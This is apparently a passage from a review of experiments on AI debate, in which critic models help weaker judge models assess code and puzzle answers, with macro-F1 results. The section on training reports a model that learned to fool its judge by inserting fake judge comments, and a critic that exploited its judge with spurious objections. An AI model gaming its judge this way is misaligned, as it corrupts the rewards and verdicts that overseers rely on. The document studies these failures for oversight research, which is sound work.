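A judge that accepts every answer can have high accuracy while catching no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight regardless of how many there are of each.

For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The F1 score combines them:

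F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score for right answers uses the judge's acceptances in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

The measure shows a difference between the two judges in the illustration above that accuracy does not. Out of 100 answers, 84 are right and 16 are wrong. The consultancy judge rejects 5% of each, or 4.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones. Its precision on wrong answers is 0.8/5 = 16% and its recall is 5%, which gives an F1 of 0.08.

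| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 79% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

A gain in macro-F1 therefore doesn't imply a gain in accuracy, but the two usually rose together in Elasky and colleagues' results.

### Three gains and two null results

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. The table's accuracy columns show the share of answers each model labelled correctly, and the last column shows how much debate improved on consultancy.

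| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge with the answer alone | Critic | Judge after debate | Gain in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76% | 91% | 92% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63% | 78% | 81% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78% | 89% | 88% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83% | 80% | 83% | +1.4 |
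| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 75% | 76% | 78% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are significant, although the third shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. The last two are not, and the experiment was large enough to show that a gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely for those pairs. In the harder comparison, adding the critic's opening to the bare answer raised macro-F1 by 14 to 19 points for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

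The main benefit of debate over consultancy was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong answer in 18.3% of all its verdicts under consultancy and 8.3% under debate, while its rejections of right answers fell from 0.8% to zero. Consultancy made this judge more willing to accept whatever the proposer defended, and in debate the critic gave it reasons to refuse.

The pattern depends on the baseline, though. Compared with Opus 4.5 judging alone and seeing only the answer, debate helped it recognise correct solutions to puzzles it could seldom solve itself, but did not help it catch mistakes. Wrongly rejected solutions fell from 21.0% of its verdicts to 0.8%, while wrongly accepted answers rose slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%.

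### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a gain. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table supports the view that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge. Where debate helped, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge with the answer alone. With gpt-oss, the critic was less accurate than the judge, and with the smallest Qwen judge the two were about equal. Checking was easier than solving for the stronger model in all five pairs, so this was not enough to make debate help.

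The programming problem "Construct a tree" shows how a useful objection works. Given two numbers, n and s, the program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n or above a certain maximum. When the judge saw only the answer, it worked through the examples in the problem and one trivial case, then accepted the program.

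In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other subtrees has one. The judge worked this out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case the program would attempt even though the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. It correctly rejected the program. The critic's point let the judge assess the whole program by doing a small calculation.

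In another problem, the critic raised an equally good objection, but the judge dismissed it. The proposer's program worked for every positive n but printed 4 instead of 1 for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for n = 0, but the program had no such rule. The judge reported 99% confidence in its verdict.

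To see how common this behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts where the judge's verdict was correct and record whether the judge had done its own checking.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
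| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less after a critic had spoken. The rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, a drop too large for sampling error to explain. The rates are still rough, with margins of error of 10 to 13 points for the code judges, and no person verified the reviewer's labels.

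It is less clear that the lack of checking caused the null results. In both of those pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge, which could explain the results by itself. None of the five pairs combined a much better critic with a judge that did not check, which would be needed to separate the two conditions. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions failed in the same pairs.

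### Did the arguments matter, or only the verdict?

The critic chose its position rather than being assigned a side, so its disagreement was evidence even without its arguments. A judge that ignored every argument and copied the critic's verdict would have scored 91%, 78% and 89% on the three pairs where debate helped. The actual scores were 92%, 81% and 88%.

The judges could therefore have reached these accuracies just by deferring to a better-informed critic. The high checking rates and the tree problem suggest they did more than that. But no condition gave the judge the critic's verdict without the reasons, which would have shown how much the reasons added. This matters for oversight because a judge that only copies the critic would approve bad answers whenever the critic had its own reasons to approve them.

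Elasky and colleagues found that two Qwen judges did no better with two independent consultants, each defending its own answer, than with one. Macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger judge and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. More text from the stronger model was evidently not enough without an assessment of the answer in question.

More rounds did not help either. For the three judges that benefited, the verdict after the critic's opening matched the verdict after the full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems. On code with the larger Qwen pair, stopping after the opening reduced token use from about 60,000 per problem to 31,000. All the measurable benefit came from one independent criticism, so this success owes little to the exchange of replies that distinguishes debate from a simple review.

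### What happens when the judge improves

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the proposer and critic, and kept the transcripts the same. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt that left out such instructions. The scores are macro-F1.

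| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The score after debate barely changed, but the gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 1.9, which is not significant, because the judge did better without the critic. For the 35B judge, about half of the original gain came from a prompt that had made it worse at judging alone. Any result on debate with shared inputs could have the same problem, since a clumsy instruction to the judge can make debate appear to help.

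The same experiment helps explain why debate produced these gains but little or no gain on closed text questions. Debate brought the judge roughly up to the critic's level, so the gain depended on how far below that level the judge had started, and a judge as capable as the critic had little to gain.

### How far the result reaches

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before relying on debate for a new kind of task. They also caution that their test for when debate will help applies less directly to debates in which experimenters assign opposing sides.

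Results also depend on the benchmark. In the same research group's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame faulty tests. One task asked for a series from 1 to 10 January inclusive, which is ten days, but its test required nine. A judge that accepted a ten-day answer because of a sound argument would be marked wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks, so the explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require rerunning the experiments on corrected tasks.

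Pilot debates on mathematics went badly for another reason. Models often reached the right final answer through steps that did not support it, and critics did not challenge those steps. The researchers then collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. Refuting a step in such a solution is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, whereas one failing input was enough to show that the solution to the tree problem was wrong.

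### Can a judge check a fact?

The judges could test all the successful objections in code and puzzles using only the problem itself. They could not run the programs, but they could trace a short input by hand or compare a proposed rule with the example grids.

A question of fact may offer nothing similar. A judge who never learned the answer and has no reason to believe one debater over the other gets little usable information from their statements, as in the earlier boiling point example.

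This suggests that debate should help less with knowledge questions than with code or logic, though Elasky and colleagues tested no questions of fact. Their data offer some indirect support. Critics wrongly rejected a correct solution in at most 1.7% of the puzzle debates but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates. The researchers suggest that a false rule is hard to defend against several worked examples, while a false trace of a program can look convincing to anyone who does not run the program. If objections become less reliable as they become harder to check, objections about obscure facts could be even less reliable. But different models worked on the puzzles and the code, so the tasks may not fully explain the difference.

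The inference is also too strong if it means that a judge can never assess a factual argument, because most judges know something about the subject. Suppose Bob wrongly says that the gene BRCA1 is on chromosome 13, along with BRCA2. A judge who remembers that the two genes are on different chromosomes could catch the mistake. A debater can often connect an unfamiliar claim to something the judge already knows.

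The most direct evidence is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known facts, people became more accurate after debates even though they couldn't look anything up. Some AI judges improved, but others got worse.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested weak judges on expert questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of stronger models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept only questions that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly, 620 in all. Each model defended its own answer, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B. In a comparison condition, the judge read both models' arguments, but neither model saw the other's.

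The table averages the results over both judges and both pairs. Its last column shows how often the more accurate model of each pair was right.

| Benchmark | Judge alone | Two separate arguments | Debate | Better model of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 62% |

Overall, judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% after debates, but this 30-point difference is not a fair measure of what debate adds. The judge alone had to choose from all the options, while the debate narrowed them to two, one of which was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. The comparison lacks a baseline in which the judge sees the two candidate answers without any arguments.

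Even without that baseline, the results are discouraging. Judges were 57.0% accurate when the models argued separately, and letting the models answer each other lowered that by about eight points. Always siding with the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judges did worse after debates than a coin toss.

GPT-4o-mini did better on GPQA. It was 64% and 69% accurate after debates between the two pairs, which is above chance but only two or three points higher than with separate arguments. Both judges are small by current standards, and a newer one might follow the exchanges better.

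Jiang and colleagues had more success when they let the models adopt each other's answers after looking for the point that caused their disagreement. The models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the final answers were right in 62.1% of cases. But the judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed almost nothing, because it accepted the agreed answer in at least 99.5% of cases, including when that answer was wrong. The method therefore depends on the models being honest.

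This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of factual knowledge, because the expert questions also require reasoning. A cleaner experiment would use the same judge and debaters on two sets of questions that the judge finds equally hard, one that requires unfamiliar facts and one that requires calculations the judge could verify. If the inference is correct, debate should help more with the calculation questions.

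### Debate during training

Most of these experiments test a judge's single verdict on an answer from a model that has finished training. Judging is harder during training, because the model keeps adapting to whatever the judge rewards. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic helps the judge with this problem in the maths experiments described earlier, where Bob criticises Alice's solutions and a weaker judge decides Alice's reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

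Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. Alice's solutions began to include fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its verdicts became less and less accurate, and Alice's accuracy eventually fell even as the rewards rose.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer with Bob's criticism. Alice's accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and then held steady instead of declining. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the decline may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

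The result depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier maths problems. The solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

These results do not show that debate improves one-off judgments of knowledge questions. The 74.7% is the accuracy of Alice's solutions after training, and does not directly measure how often the judge was right. Bob mainly kept the judge reliable while Alice was learning to fool it. An answer from a model that has not trained against that judge should contain fewer tricks that fool it, so a critic could be valuable in training and still add little to a single verdict.

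The subject also matters. A judge can in principle redo a step in a solution, though it often fails to. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but false arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjects where nobody can verify the answer.
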